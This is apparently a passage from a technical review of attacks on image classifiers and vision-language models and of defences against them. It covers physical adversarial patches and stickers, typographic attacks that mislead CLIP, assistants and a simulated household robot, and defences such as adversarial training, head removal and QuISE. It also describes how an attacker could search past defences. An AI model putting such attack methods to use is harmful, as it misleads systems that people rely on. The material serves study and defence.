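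The classifier recognised printed copies without the attack every time. When it did not give the attacked copies the attacker's label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. Only two objects were tested in print, but the attack also usually worked in larger simulated tests. The classifier gave the attacker's label in an average of 83.4% of views across 200 simulated cases with ten different 3D objects, and 96.4% in a digital test with 1,000 flat pictures.

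So a moving camera is not a general defence. But the method isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the range the attacker planned for, and some ranges are too wide for any pattern to work.

### Stickers and patches

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports a more direct test of the claim that a moving car is safe from attack, using black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. A majority vote over those frames would therefore have produced the attackers' label. According to Athalye and colleagues, the method optimised the pattern over a fixed set of real photographs instead of random transformations.

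The argument then moved to detectors, which search a whole scene for the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) supported the claim in its title with data that the sticker researchers had shared. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented a method that fools two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and also works on physical objects, though it needs large perturbations. All three researchers had worked on the earlier paper that argued there was no need to worry.

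Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. The attacker again uses expectation over transformation, but also averages over background photographs x and positions l:

maximise over p: E over x, l, t of [log P(yₜ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p placed at location l after transformation t. The patch only has to influence the model's output more than anything else in the picture does, so it can work without disguising the object or even touching it.

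In a physical demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a patch on the table that was designed to trigger the label "toaster", the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They point out that an attacker could share the patch online for others to print.

Like a written word, a finished patch is visible, works on many objects, and needs no further computation. But an attacker first has to compute it using a model, and it may not transfer to the model in the camera.

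### Whether robustness requires visibility

A pattern that must work from many views can't rely on fine detail that only some of those views preserve, so it generally has to be coarser or stronger. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. The average change per pixel, measured in a colour space that approximates human perception, was about 100 times larger for their simulated 3D objects than for their flat pictures. Some of their pictures still looked identical to the originals, while others had noticeable changes. The road-sign stickers and the patch are plainly visible.

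Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, showed that a printed attack can remain faint if the attacker takes enough trouble and the view hardly changes. They write the whole system as

y = f(d(x + δ))

where f is the model, δ is the perturbation, and d stands for everything that the printer, the camera and the cropping program do to the picture. PGD needs a gradient, but nobody can differentiate a printer. So at each step they printed the current picture, photographed it, and computed the gradient at the photograph. They then applied that gradient to the file as if d had changed nothing. The shortcut works because brightening a spot in the file also brightens it in the photograph. The size of the slope may be wrong, but its sign is usually right, and PGD uses only the sign.

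The physical test used six ImageNet pictures, printed on an office laser printer and photographed with a hand-held phone. Before the attack, ResNet-50 recognised five of the six, both as files and as photographs. The table shows how many it still recognised after 12 steps of PGD.

| ε (of 255) | Ordinary PGD: file | Ordinary PGD: photo | With printer and camera: file | With printer and camera: photo |
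|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The perturbations that worked best in photographs worked less well on the digital files, so they had adapted to the particular printer and camera. With ε = 4, which people can hardly see, none of the attacks survived. The experiment is a counterexample to the view that physical attacks must be visible, but a small one. It covers six pictures seen nearly head-on, and the attacker had to print and photograph the page at every step. Combining the method with expectation over transformation might let faint patterns withstand changing conditions, but Xu and colleagues leave that to future work.

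They also tested patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the attacker could alter an artwork on a rectangular surface in the street. Over 20 scenes, a detector's average precision, a score that falls with missed objects and false alarms, was 43.3% with the unaltered artwork. Attacks that accounted for the simulator's lighting and rendering reduced it to 17.1% at ε = 4 and 4.2% at ε = 8. An attack that ignored lighting and rendering reduced it only to 38.7%, even with no limit on the changes. In this simulation, at least, accounting for lighting and rendering mattered more than being free to make the patch conspicuous.

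Attackers therefore trade off how faint the pattern is, how wide a range of views it covers, and how accurately they can simulate or measure what happens to it between the object and the model. A written word avoids most of this trade-off because sign-makers already know how to make letters readable from different places.

### Handwriting compared with digital lettering

Typographic attacks began with a physical demonstration, the label on the apple, but most later studies add the words digitally. Westerhoff and colleagues checked whether this exaggerates the danger by comparing SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes with versions of the same photographs in which the words were added digitally. They set the digital words in Roboto, a standard computer font, and matched the colour of the original ink.

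Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and the digital text by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital attacks are a good substitute for real ones, but by this measure the digital version overstates the effect by more than a third. Part of the gap may come from the font, which is neater than most handwriting. The researchers also added the digital words after taking the photographs, so the lighting, angle and camera did not affect those words, which may explain some of the difference.

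Against the average CLIP-style model with over 90% accuracy on the cleaned photographs, the handwriting succeeded on 359 of about 1,160 photographs. The digital text succeeded on 341 of those 359 (95%), and on another 154 where the handwriting failed. A digital failure is therefore good evidence that the handwritten version would also fail, but a digital success is weaker evidence that it would work.

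Large vision-language models behaved differently. For eight of the twelve, the handwriting did more damage than the digital text.

| Model | Accuracy, handwriting | Accuracy, digital text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 94.6% |

On average, digital text fooled these models on only 62% of the photographs where handwriting had succeeded. This may be because a language model can detect that neat computer lettering doesn't belong in the scene, but Westerhoff and colleagues did not test that explanation. Digital tests can therefore also underestimate how often the physical attack fools assistants.

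Westerhoff and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the CLIP-style models fell as the note covered a larger share of the photograph, as expected from the arithmetic of letter sizes. However, this is a correlation between different photographs, since nobody photographed the same scene with notes of several sizes. Photographs with larger notes may also show smaller or less central objects, which would make the right answer harder to find.

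### Text in rooms and on roads

An attacker can also choose the text's wording and position to suit the scene. *SceneTAP* (2024) uses a language model to plan both. On its digital test sets, three open vision-language models gave wrong answers 26.0% of the time with no attack, 39.6% with text in the centre of the picture, 38.1% with text in the margin, and 56.6% with the planned text. For ChatGPT-4o, the rates were about 15.8%, 23.4%, 19.1% and 33.8%. Compared with no attack, the planned text raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points for the open models and 18 for ChatGPT-4o. *Not What You Asked For*, the household-robot study, reports that SceneTAP's text also misled models in physical settings.

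Driving is a harder case because a car has to respond to signs that are still far away. By the formula above, a letter 20 cm tall at 30 metres is 11 pixels tall in the full frame but only 1.3 pixels tall after the frame shrinks to 224 pixels across. In *The Vulnerability of Autonomous Driving to Typographic Attacks*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) study text attacks on vision-language models that answer questions about what is in the scene and what the car should do. They also discuss how an attacker could carry out such attacks physically, but this discussion argues for feasibility and doesn't give a measured success rate on the road.

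*Not What You Asked For* cites CHAI, a 2026 study that optimises both the wording of a sign and its appearance, including its colour, font and position. CHAI's signs succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with a real robotic vehicle. This rate is not a fair estimate for ordinary handwriting, which is not optimised in this way.

The household-robot study is a simulation. A robot must find an object that the user has named, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. The original robot software, HomeRobot, recognises objects with a detector that the researchers consider immune to printed text, so they added CLIP.

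1. The detector draws a box around each object it sees.
2. CLIP compares the picture inside each box with the name of the requested object.
3. If the best match has a cosine similarity above 0.28, the program labels that object as the goal, whatever the detector called it.
4. The program stores the label in a 3D map, and the robot later uses the map to decide what to pick up.

The researchers placed a sticker with the name of the requested object closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself. Without stickers, the wrong objects had similarities of 0.17 to 0.25 and the right ones 0.28 to 0.30. A sticker with "cup" written on it can match the word about as well as a real cup does, so no similarity threshold would accept the cup and reject the sticker.

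Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 trials and failed only at the final step in another 49. The researchers used these 59 trials to test the stickers, since in the others they could not have told the effect of the sticker from an ordinary failure. With the stickers in place, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, it took the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the knife's box.

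In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker did not change the robot's behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the viewing angle, obstacles in front of the sticker, and boxes that cut off part of the text, all of which would also stop a person from reading it.

The study describes its conditions as physical and uncontrolled, but the stickers and the camera were virtual. The researchers also placed the stickers on unobstructed surfaces, at camera height and facing the robot's expected route. The 67.8% figure therefore applies to well-placed text and to a robot that they had made dependent on CLIP. The study's main contribution is to show that, in every successful attack, the robot acted on the wrong label in its map without looking at the object again.

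Whether a moving camera protects a system depends on how the system combines its frames. Lu and colleagues expected it to protect a car because most frames would be correct. If an attack succeeds in 5% of frames, a majority vote will almost never be wrong. But a robot that stores the first convincing match can be fooled by a single bad frame. Over 60 frames, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, if the frames are independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. A perturbation that works from only one angle might therefore mislead the robot, even though it would do little to the car.

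## Defences against each attack, and whether they carry over

Defences against gradient-based perturbations train a model to give the same answer under every small change to the pixels. Defences against typographic attacks stop a model from using text in the image when it names an object, but they usually make it somewhat worse at reading. Judging by how the methods work, a model protected against one attack is probably still vulnerable to the other.

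### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the most damaging version of each image within a norm bound:

min over θ: E over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attacker's task and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

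1. The program takes a batch of training images and runs PGD on each one against the current weights.
2. It computes the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss.
4. It computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones suited the old weights.

With ten PGD steps per image, each update costs about eleven times as much as an ordinary one.

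For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. If m is the score in favour of the correct class, the worst change lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises the loss at m − ε‖w‖₁ instead of at m. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 4/255, this subtracts 23.6 from the score. The classifier can reduce this amount only by shrinking weights that add little to its accuracy, and faint patterns spread over the whole picture depend on those weights.

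Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Networks trained normally get about 95% of the unaltered images right and almost none of the attacked ones. Later training methods have raised accuracy under attack, but it is still well below 95%.

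CLIP presents a further difficulty, because its users choose the classes after training. Adversarial training on one labelled dataset could make CLIP robust on those classes and spoil it for others. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) keeps the text encoder fixed and uses the zero-shot probability of the correct caption in the loss:

L = −log p_y(x + δ)

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses no labels or captions. It trains a new image encoder f so that its embedding of a perturbed picture stays close to the embedding that the original encoder f₀ gave the unperturbed one:

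min over θ: E over x of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²]

Because the new encoder's outputs stay close to the old one's, an assistant such as LLaVA can use it without retraining its language model. TeCoA fits the encoder to the labels used in fine-tuning, so it is less likely to preserve what CLIP learned about everything else. Both methods typically use small perturbation bounds, between 1/255 and 4/255.

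### What a certified radius guarantees

A model that withstands PGD may still fail against a better attack. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a radius R can alter the label. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius, measured in L2, is

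R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16. This covers a change of about 0.76 steps, on a 255-step scale, to every value in a 224 by 224 picture. It does not cover a change of 4 steps to every value, which has an L2 size of 6.1.

The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network. Because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

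### Changing the comparison between image and caption

The mildest typographic defences leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged. In the earlier four-entry example, a picture of a dog had "cat" written on it, and the last two entries of each embedding stood for written words. Deleting those entries from the picture and caption embeddings leaves only the information about the dog, so the picture best matches the "dog" caption.

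In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau proposed a defence against typographic attacks that uses a linear projection to keep the directions CLIP uses for objects and remove those it uses for writing. The projection has to be learned because CLIP's embeddings do not have separate entries for objects and writing. Features that respond to both words and objects limit how well it can work.

Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, changes the captions instead. It inserts a token in front of every class name, roughly "a photo of a [token] dog", where the token is a vector found by training, not a real word. In the four-entry example, a good token would move the caption for "dog" to (1, 0, 0, 0), which no longer matches the written word. CLIP keeps its ability to read, because a user who wants it can leave the token out. But the method does not work for an assistant such as LLaVA,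 which does not compare pictures with captions.

### Retraining on pictures with misleading text

PAINT (patching with interpolation), by Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic typographic attacks labelled with the true object. Fine-tuning alone could damage other skills, so PAINT mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

A larger α gives more protection and moves the model further from the original CLIP.

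Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, borrowed a technique that developers use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. For a picture of a dog with "cat" written on it, the preferred answer y₊ is "dog" and the rejected answer y₋ is "cat". Training starts from a copy of CLIP's image encoder f₀ and leaves the text encoder T unchanged. One version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

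L = −log σ(βh), where h = 100 · (f(x) − f₀(x)) · (T(y₊) − T(y₋))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new encoder may drift. h measures how much the new encoder has shifted the picture towards "dog" and away from "cat", using CLIP's scale factor of 100. Before training, h is 0. If "dog" started 0.025 behind "cat" and is now 0.010 ahead, h is 100 × 0.035 = 3.5. The strength of the training signal is σ(−βh), which for β = 1 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03, so the picture has little further influence on the weights. A second term penalises any change in the model's outputs for pictures without added text.

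Afzali and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets, including pets, cars, flowers and satellite images. They took the results for the older defences from the Defense-Prefix paper.

| Defence | What it changes | Average accuracy with a wrong class name on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.3% |
| Learned projection | image embedding | 35.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | captions | 40.6% |
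| PAINT | weights | 46.3% |
| Preference optimisation, DPO | image encoder | 49.0% |
| Preference optimisation, KTO | image encoder | 51.7% |

KTO is a variant that judges each answer as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Ordinary CLIP scored 58.7% on these datasets without added text, so KTO recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack. Much of its average lead over PAINT comes from the satellite images, where it beat the best older defence by 19.6 points, compared with an average of 3.4 points on the other seven datasets. On unaltered flower pictures, it scored 5.6 points lower than the best older defence.

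Afzali and colleagues also made the loss of reading ability adjustable. They trained a single linear layer W on top of both encoders. Such a layer scales different directions in the embedding by different factors, called singular values, and after training they raised all these factors to a power t. Because W acts on both the picture and the caption, a direction with a factor of 0.8 contributes 0.8² = 0.64 of its original amount to their similarity at t = 1, 0.41 at t = 2 and 1.56 at t = −1. Larger values of t made the model favour objects, negative values made it favour writing, and better accuracy on one always came with worse accuracy on the other.

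### Switching off text features

Instead of retraining CLIP, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for the features that respond to writing and set them to zero. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector inside CLIP as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 49,152 features for a vector with 768 entries. They selected every feature j that was clearly more active on pictures with added text than on the same pictures without it:

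average fⱼ with text > average fⱼ without text + τ

They then added features that pointed in similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, and suppressing them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The table shows CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes.

| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | Materzyńska's set (180) | PAINT's set (110) |
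|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 54% | 63% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 83% | 66% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72% | 79% | 67% |
| Both | 73% | 88% | 67% |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance, but on its own their method beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT's set, which is so small that one percentage point is about one photograph. Combining the two methods helped most on Materzyńska's set. They are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the captions and theirs changes the image encoder.

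### Switching off attention heads

Dyslexify, the defence by Hufe and colleagues, removes whole attention heads. It tests the heads in order, starting with those that attend most strongly to text. It keeps a head switched off if doing so raises accuracy on pictures with a wrong class name written on them, and skips it otherwise. The search stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. The class token no longer receives anything from the removed heads, but the patch vectors keep their information.

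The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes for five OpenCLIP models. In the reading test, the model had to choose from a short list the word shown in a picture. The last column gives results for a simpler defence, which runs text-detection software on each picture and heavily blurs any text it finds.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with wrong text | Change on clean pictures | Reading accuracy | Wrong text, detected and blurred |
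|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | +0.6 | 55.5% → 25.0% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | −0.2 | 65.8% → 35.5% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | −0.3 | 63.5% → 51.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | −0.7 | 65.1% → 51.4% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | −0.3 | 74.8% → 54.5% | 80.8% |

ViT-G gains the most, at 22.06 points. On these classes the method lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. The models lose much more in reading, 12 to 30 points with the short list and 9 to 20 with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where misleading text is a greater danger than being unable to read.

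Removing attention heads may suit skin-cancer screening, where the model hardly needs to read because a lesion has nothing useful written on it. A CLIP-style model for skin lesions classified 84.1% of one set of melanoma pictures correctly. Misleading text lowered this to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Detecting and blurring text beat head removal on all five models and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues object that the software has to process every picture, while removing heads adds no work once the right heads have been found. The objection is fair, but an operator with the computing power to run text detection gets better protection from it, at least on digitally added text. Blurring also erases text that a user may want the model to read.

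Liu and colleagues reduced the damage to clean pictures by switching heads off only when they respond unusually strongly. For each selected head, their program measures the size φ of its contribution to the class token, and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation s on pictures without text. It switches the head off if

(φ − μ) / s > θ

The results below are averages over the same five model sizes. In the last two rows, Liu and colleagues chose the heads by their text-attribution score.

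| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's set | PAINT's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Text heads always off | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Text heads off when unusually active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Switching heads off selectively helped ViT-bigG much more than average when the heads were chosen in a different way. The model lost 2.9 points of accuracy on clean pictures with the heads always off, but only 0.4 with selective switching. However, a street sign that the user wants to read may activate the same heads as an attack, so the method preserves accuracy on clean pictures mainly when they contain no writing.

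Finding the heads has also become faster. In their study of random directions, Liu and colleagues needed 1,280 pictures and less than a minute for each model, while Dyslexify's full search took over an hour for ViT-B, the smallest model. But switching off heads still hardly helps large vision-language models.

Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, so the published success rates apply only to attackers who do not adapt. They argue that an adaptive attack is not feasible because nobody can compute a gradient with respect to a written word. But an attacker could, without gradients, try a thousand class names, fonts and positions on a model with its text heads removed and keep whatever still works. Goh and colleagues found their most effective words by this kind of search.

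### Replacing the text in the picture

An operator who uses a commercial assistant cannot change its weights or remove its attention heads. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) describe a defence that requires only sending pictures and reading the answers. They first tested what makes inserted text harmful, using 600 attacked pictures and two open assistants. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the attack and 88.9% without it. Changing the text's appearance (slight blur, lower contrast, half size, tilt or another font) raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its content raised it to 86.6%.

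They also compared replacement words and found that the safest ones have nothing to do with the question. QuISE uses such words as follows.

1. The assistant lists the text it can see, and text-detection software finds where each piece is.
2. The assistant picks out the pieces that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. For each of these, QuISE selects two replacements that are unrelated to the question and the picture, and that differ in meaning from each other.
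4. Image-editing software writes the replacements into two copies of the picture.
5. The assistant answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE returns that answer, and otherwise it returns the answer to the original picture.

Suppose an image shows a clock with "taxi" written next to it. QuISE makes two copies of the image, replacing "taxi" with a different unrelated word in each, and the assistant should answer "clock" for both. If the user asks what a sign says, the answers for the two copies should differ, so QuISE falls back on the original image.

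The test covered 8,558 attacked pictures from SCAM, SceneTAP and the self-generated attacks of Qraitem and colleagues. The recovery rate is the share of attack-caused errors that the defence corrects. The harm rate is the share of correct answers to attacked pictures that become wrong when the defence is applied.

| Assistant | Attacked | With a prompt to check for suspicious text | With QuISE | Recovery | Harm |
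|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

Warning the assistant about suspicious text helped much less than replacing the text, and it made GPT-4.1-mini perform slightly worse. The self-generated attacks remained effective even with QuISE, which raised InternVL3.5-8B's score on those pictures from 4.5% to only 39.2%.

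The low harm rate counts only attacked pictures, so it leaves out the main drawback, which is a lower score on ordinary questions that require reading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its score on these questions. Two edited copies can agree on a wrong answer once the text that the user asked about is gone. With a single edited copy and no check for agreement, the model kept only 40.5%. Deleting the text instead of replacing it improved protection by 0.9 to 2.5 points but kept far less of the reading score. On pictures that require no reading, QuISE changed none of 9,006 predictions from right to wrong.

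QuISE also reports that, on the same attacked pictures, Defense-Prefix recovered 39.3% of the errors with a harm rate of 3.2%, and Dyslexify recovered 57.9% with a harm rate of 1.9%. Those figures come from CLIP models, which have no language model to interpret the edited picture, so they are not a fair comparison of the defences themselves. QuISE needs several calls to the assistant for each question, while the CLIP defences need one run of the network.

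### Whether perturbation defences stop words

The objective of adversarial training does not protect a model from written words. At ε = 4/255, training covers changes of up to 0.016 to each pixel value, whereas mid-grey letters on a white wall change the values by 0.5. The inner maximisation therefore cannot add a legible, high-contrast word to a picture, so the outer minimisation does not train the model to ignore one.

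FARE may even preserve CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks. Its inner maximisation allows a perturbation of zero, so FARE also trains the new encoder to match the original on unperturbed pictures. If such a picture contains a word, the original embedding includes CLIP's response to that word, and the new encoder learns to reproduce it. TeCoA has no such target and might lose some of CLIP's reading ability during fine-tuning, which would accidentally make typographic attacks less effective. Robust encoders may also rely less on fine detail and so miss small print. Running the published encoders on SCAM's photographs would test these predictions, which are based on the training objectives.

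Certificates for small changes do not cover text either. The mid-grey word in the earlier comparison had an L2 size of about 51, 44 times the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example. Stronger noise increases the radius, but even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. To cover the word, σ would have to be over 13, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no picture would be recognisable under that much noise.

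A certificate that limits the area of a change instead of its magnitude could protect against a written word. One approach classifies many narrow vertical strips of the picture separately and takes a vote. In a picture 224 pixels wide, with a strip 20 pixels wide starting at every column and wrapping around the edge, a label 40 pixels wide touches at most 59 of the 224 strips. At worst, 59 votes move from the correct class to a rival, so a lead of more than 118 votes is safe whatever is written on the label. But recognising objects from narrow strips lowers the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The guarantee also fails if the writing is wider than planned or appears in several places, as in the automated attack by Goh and colleagues.

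Blurring and shrinking pictures give a more direct comparison. Blur destroyed many of the multi-step perturbations in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. *QuISE* tested a slight blur and a reduction to half size among other changes to the text's appearance, and the average gain from all the changes was small. Slight blur leaves large letters readable. The blur that protected the OpenCLIP models was strong enough to make the words illegible, and the software applied it only where it had found text.

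### Whether typographic defences stop perturbations

QuISE leaves a picture unchanged if it finds no text. If an attacker perturbs a photograph that contains no writing, the model will therefore give the same answer with or without QuISE, unless QuISE mistakes something for text. The same is true of detecting and blurring text. By design, neither defence protects against ordinary perturbations.

A white-box attacker can also include most of the other defences in the gradient calculation and run PGD on the defended model as on the original. A learned projection is one more matrix multiplication, Defense-Prefix only changes the captions, and an encoder without some of its heads is still differentiable. Dyslexify leaves about 90% or more of the heads in place, and these still carry the object information that the perturbation has to corrupt. A perturbation made for the original model might lose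 some of its effect on the defended one, but no more than an attack loses when transferred between two very similar models.

PAINT and preference optimisation change more of the encoder, so their effect is harder to predict, but neither method trains on small worst-case perturbations. Training on random noise of the same size as the attack gave Goodfellow and colleagues' network little protection, and there is no strong reason to expect more protection from training on words.

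### Fort's combination of stickers and perturbations

Fort added a sticker with the correct class name to each CIFAR-10 picture, which removed all of CLIP's mistakes. In his examples, however, the stickers did not protect against a small adversarial perturbation.

The two results are compatible. Let m be the lead of the correct caption in cosine similarity. To a first approximation, the smallest change per pixel value that removes the lead is

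ε ≈ m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁

Suppose the sum of the slopes, ‖∇ₓm‖₁, is 20, and the sticker raises the lead from 0.03 to 0.08. The perturbation needed to erase the lead then grows from about 0.4 to 1.0 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The larger lead is enough to correct CLIP's ordinary mistakes, but both perturbations are too small to see. To protect against such perturbations, the sticker would also have to reduce the slopes.

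Fort also restricted which pixels the perturbation could change. In one example, a "deer" sticker made CLIP label a bird as a deer, and he perturbed the picture towards "automobile". CLIP gave "automobile" 98% when he could change every pixel and 96% when he left the sticker unchanged, so the attacker hardly needs to alter the writing. Perturbations confined to the sticker often failed.

He concluded that CLIP's recognition of text is less brittle than its response to the rest of the picture, but noted that the sticker's limited area might explain the result. Under the linear account, if a sticker covers a fifth of the picture and the slopes are similar everywhere, a perturbation confined to it can move the score only a fifth as far as one covering the whole picture. Restricting the perturbation to a background area of the same size would have distinguished between the two explanations.

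Fort perturbed a sticker on a picture of a bird, trying to make CLIP label it "ship". CLIP still chose the word written on the sticker, but it also gave more probability to "bird", the correct answer. He took this to mean that the perturbation had damaged CLIP's ability to read the sticker. In a further test, he cut out the "deer" sticker that he had perturbed towards "automobile" and pasted it on other pictures. The probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose slightly, but CLIP still labelled the actual object. Both the perturbation and the word had lost most of their effect outside the original picture.

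Small pixel changes can weaken a typographic attack, though Fort shows this only in selected examples on one early CLIP model. He did not test a model trained to resist either attack.

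## Does the learned link between words and things need its own robustness research?

The case for studying typographic attacks as a separate problem has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model that withstands every change within a small norm bound may still fail under larger changes, and a legible word is a larger change.
2. The attacks have different causes. A perturbation exploits sensitivity to patterns that people ignore, while a written word exploits an association that the model learned from captions and that is often useful.
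3. A model should always ignore the noise, but whether it should ignore the text depends on what the user asks.
4. Typographic attacks therefore need their own threat definitions, tests and fixes.

The first premise is true but proves little by itself, and the second is only partly true. The case depends mostly on the third.

### Why a larger norm bound does not help

One response to the first premise is to raise the bound until it covers written words. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why this fails. Let f(x) be the model's answer for a picture x, and O(x) the true label, which in practice is the one people would choose. The model labels x correctly, and the attacker changes it to x*, at a distance of at most ε. Two things can then go wrong:

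- In a sensitivity attack, the model's answer changes although the true label does not: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an invariance attack, the true label changes but the model's answer does not: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and f(x*) = f(x).

In their example, changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 turns it into a 5. Suppose no smaller change produces a different digit, and shifting the 3 slightly to one side changes 100 pixels. A model that gives the same answer after any change of up to 19 pixels may still misread the shifted 3, while one that does so for changes of up to 100 pixels reads the shifted 3 correctly but also calls the 5 a 3. No limit prevents both errors, because turning the 3 into a 5 changes fewer pixels than shifting it does.

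A better distance measure would avoid the problem if it always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The researchers tested the trade-off on a digit classifier certified to give at least 87% of test digits their original, correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. A program altered 100 digits within that limit, using the closest picture of a different digit as a guide, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits.

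| How the digits were altered | At least 70% of people agreed on a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 37% | 63% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% |

The certificate was correct, and the classifier kept the original label for 96% of the digits that the program had altered, but for many of them that label was no longer right. Undefended networks did better on this kind of attack. In a test that limited the number of changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same label as people for 80% of the digits whose correct label had changed, while five models built to resist perturbations did so for 27–58%.

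The same problem affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture, a change with an L2 size of 19. The mid-grey word in the earlier comparison had an L2 size of about 51, though the picture sizes may differ.

The first premise therefore holds as a statement about guarantees, but training within a norm bound can still have effects outside it. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at a bound of 0.2 were more vulnerable than undefended ones to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above. Norm-bounded training could therefore change how a model responds to words, for better or worse, but finding out requires an experiment.

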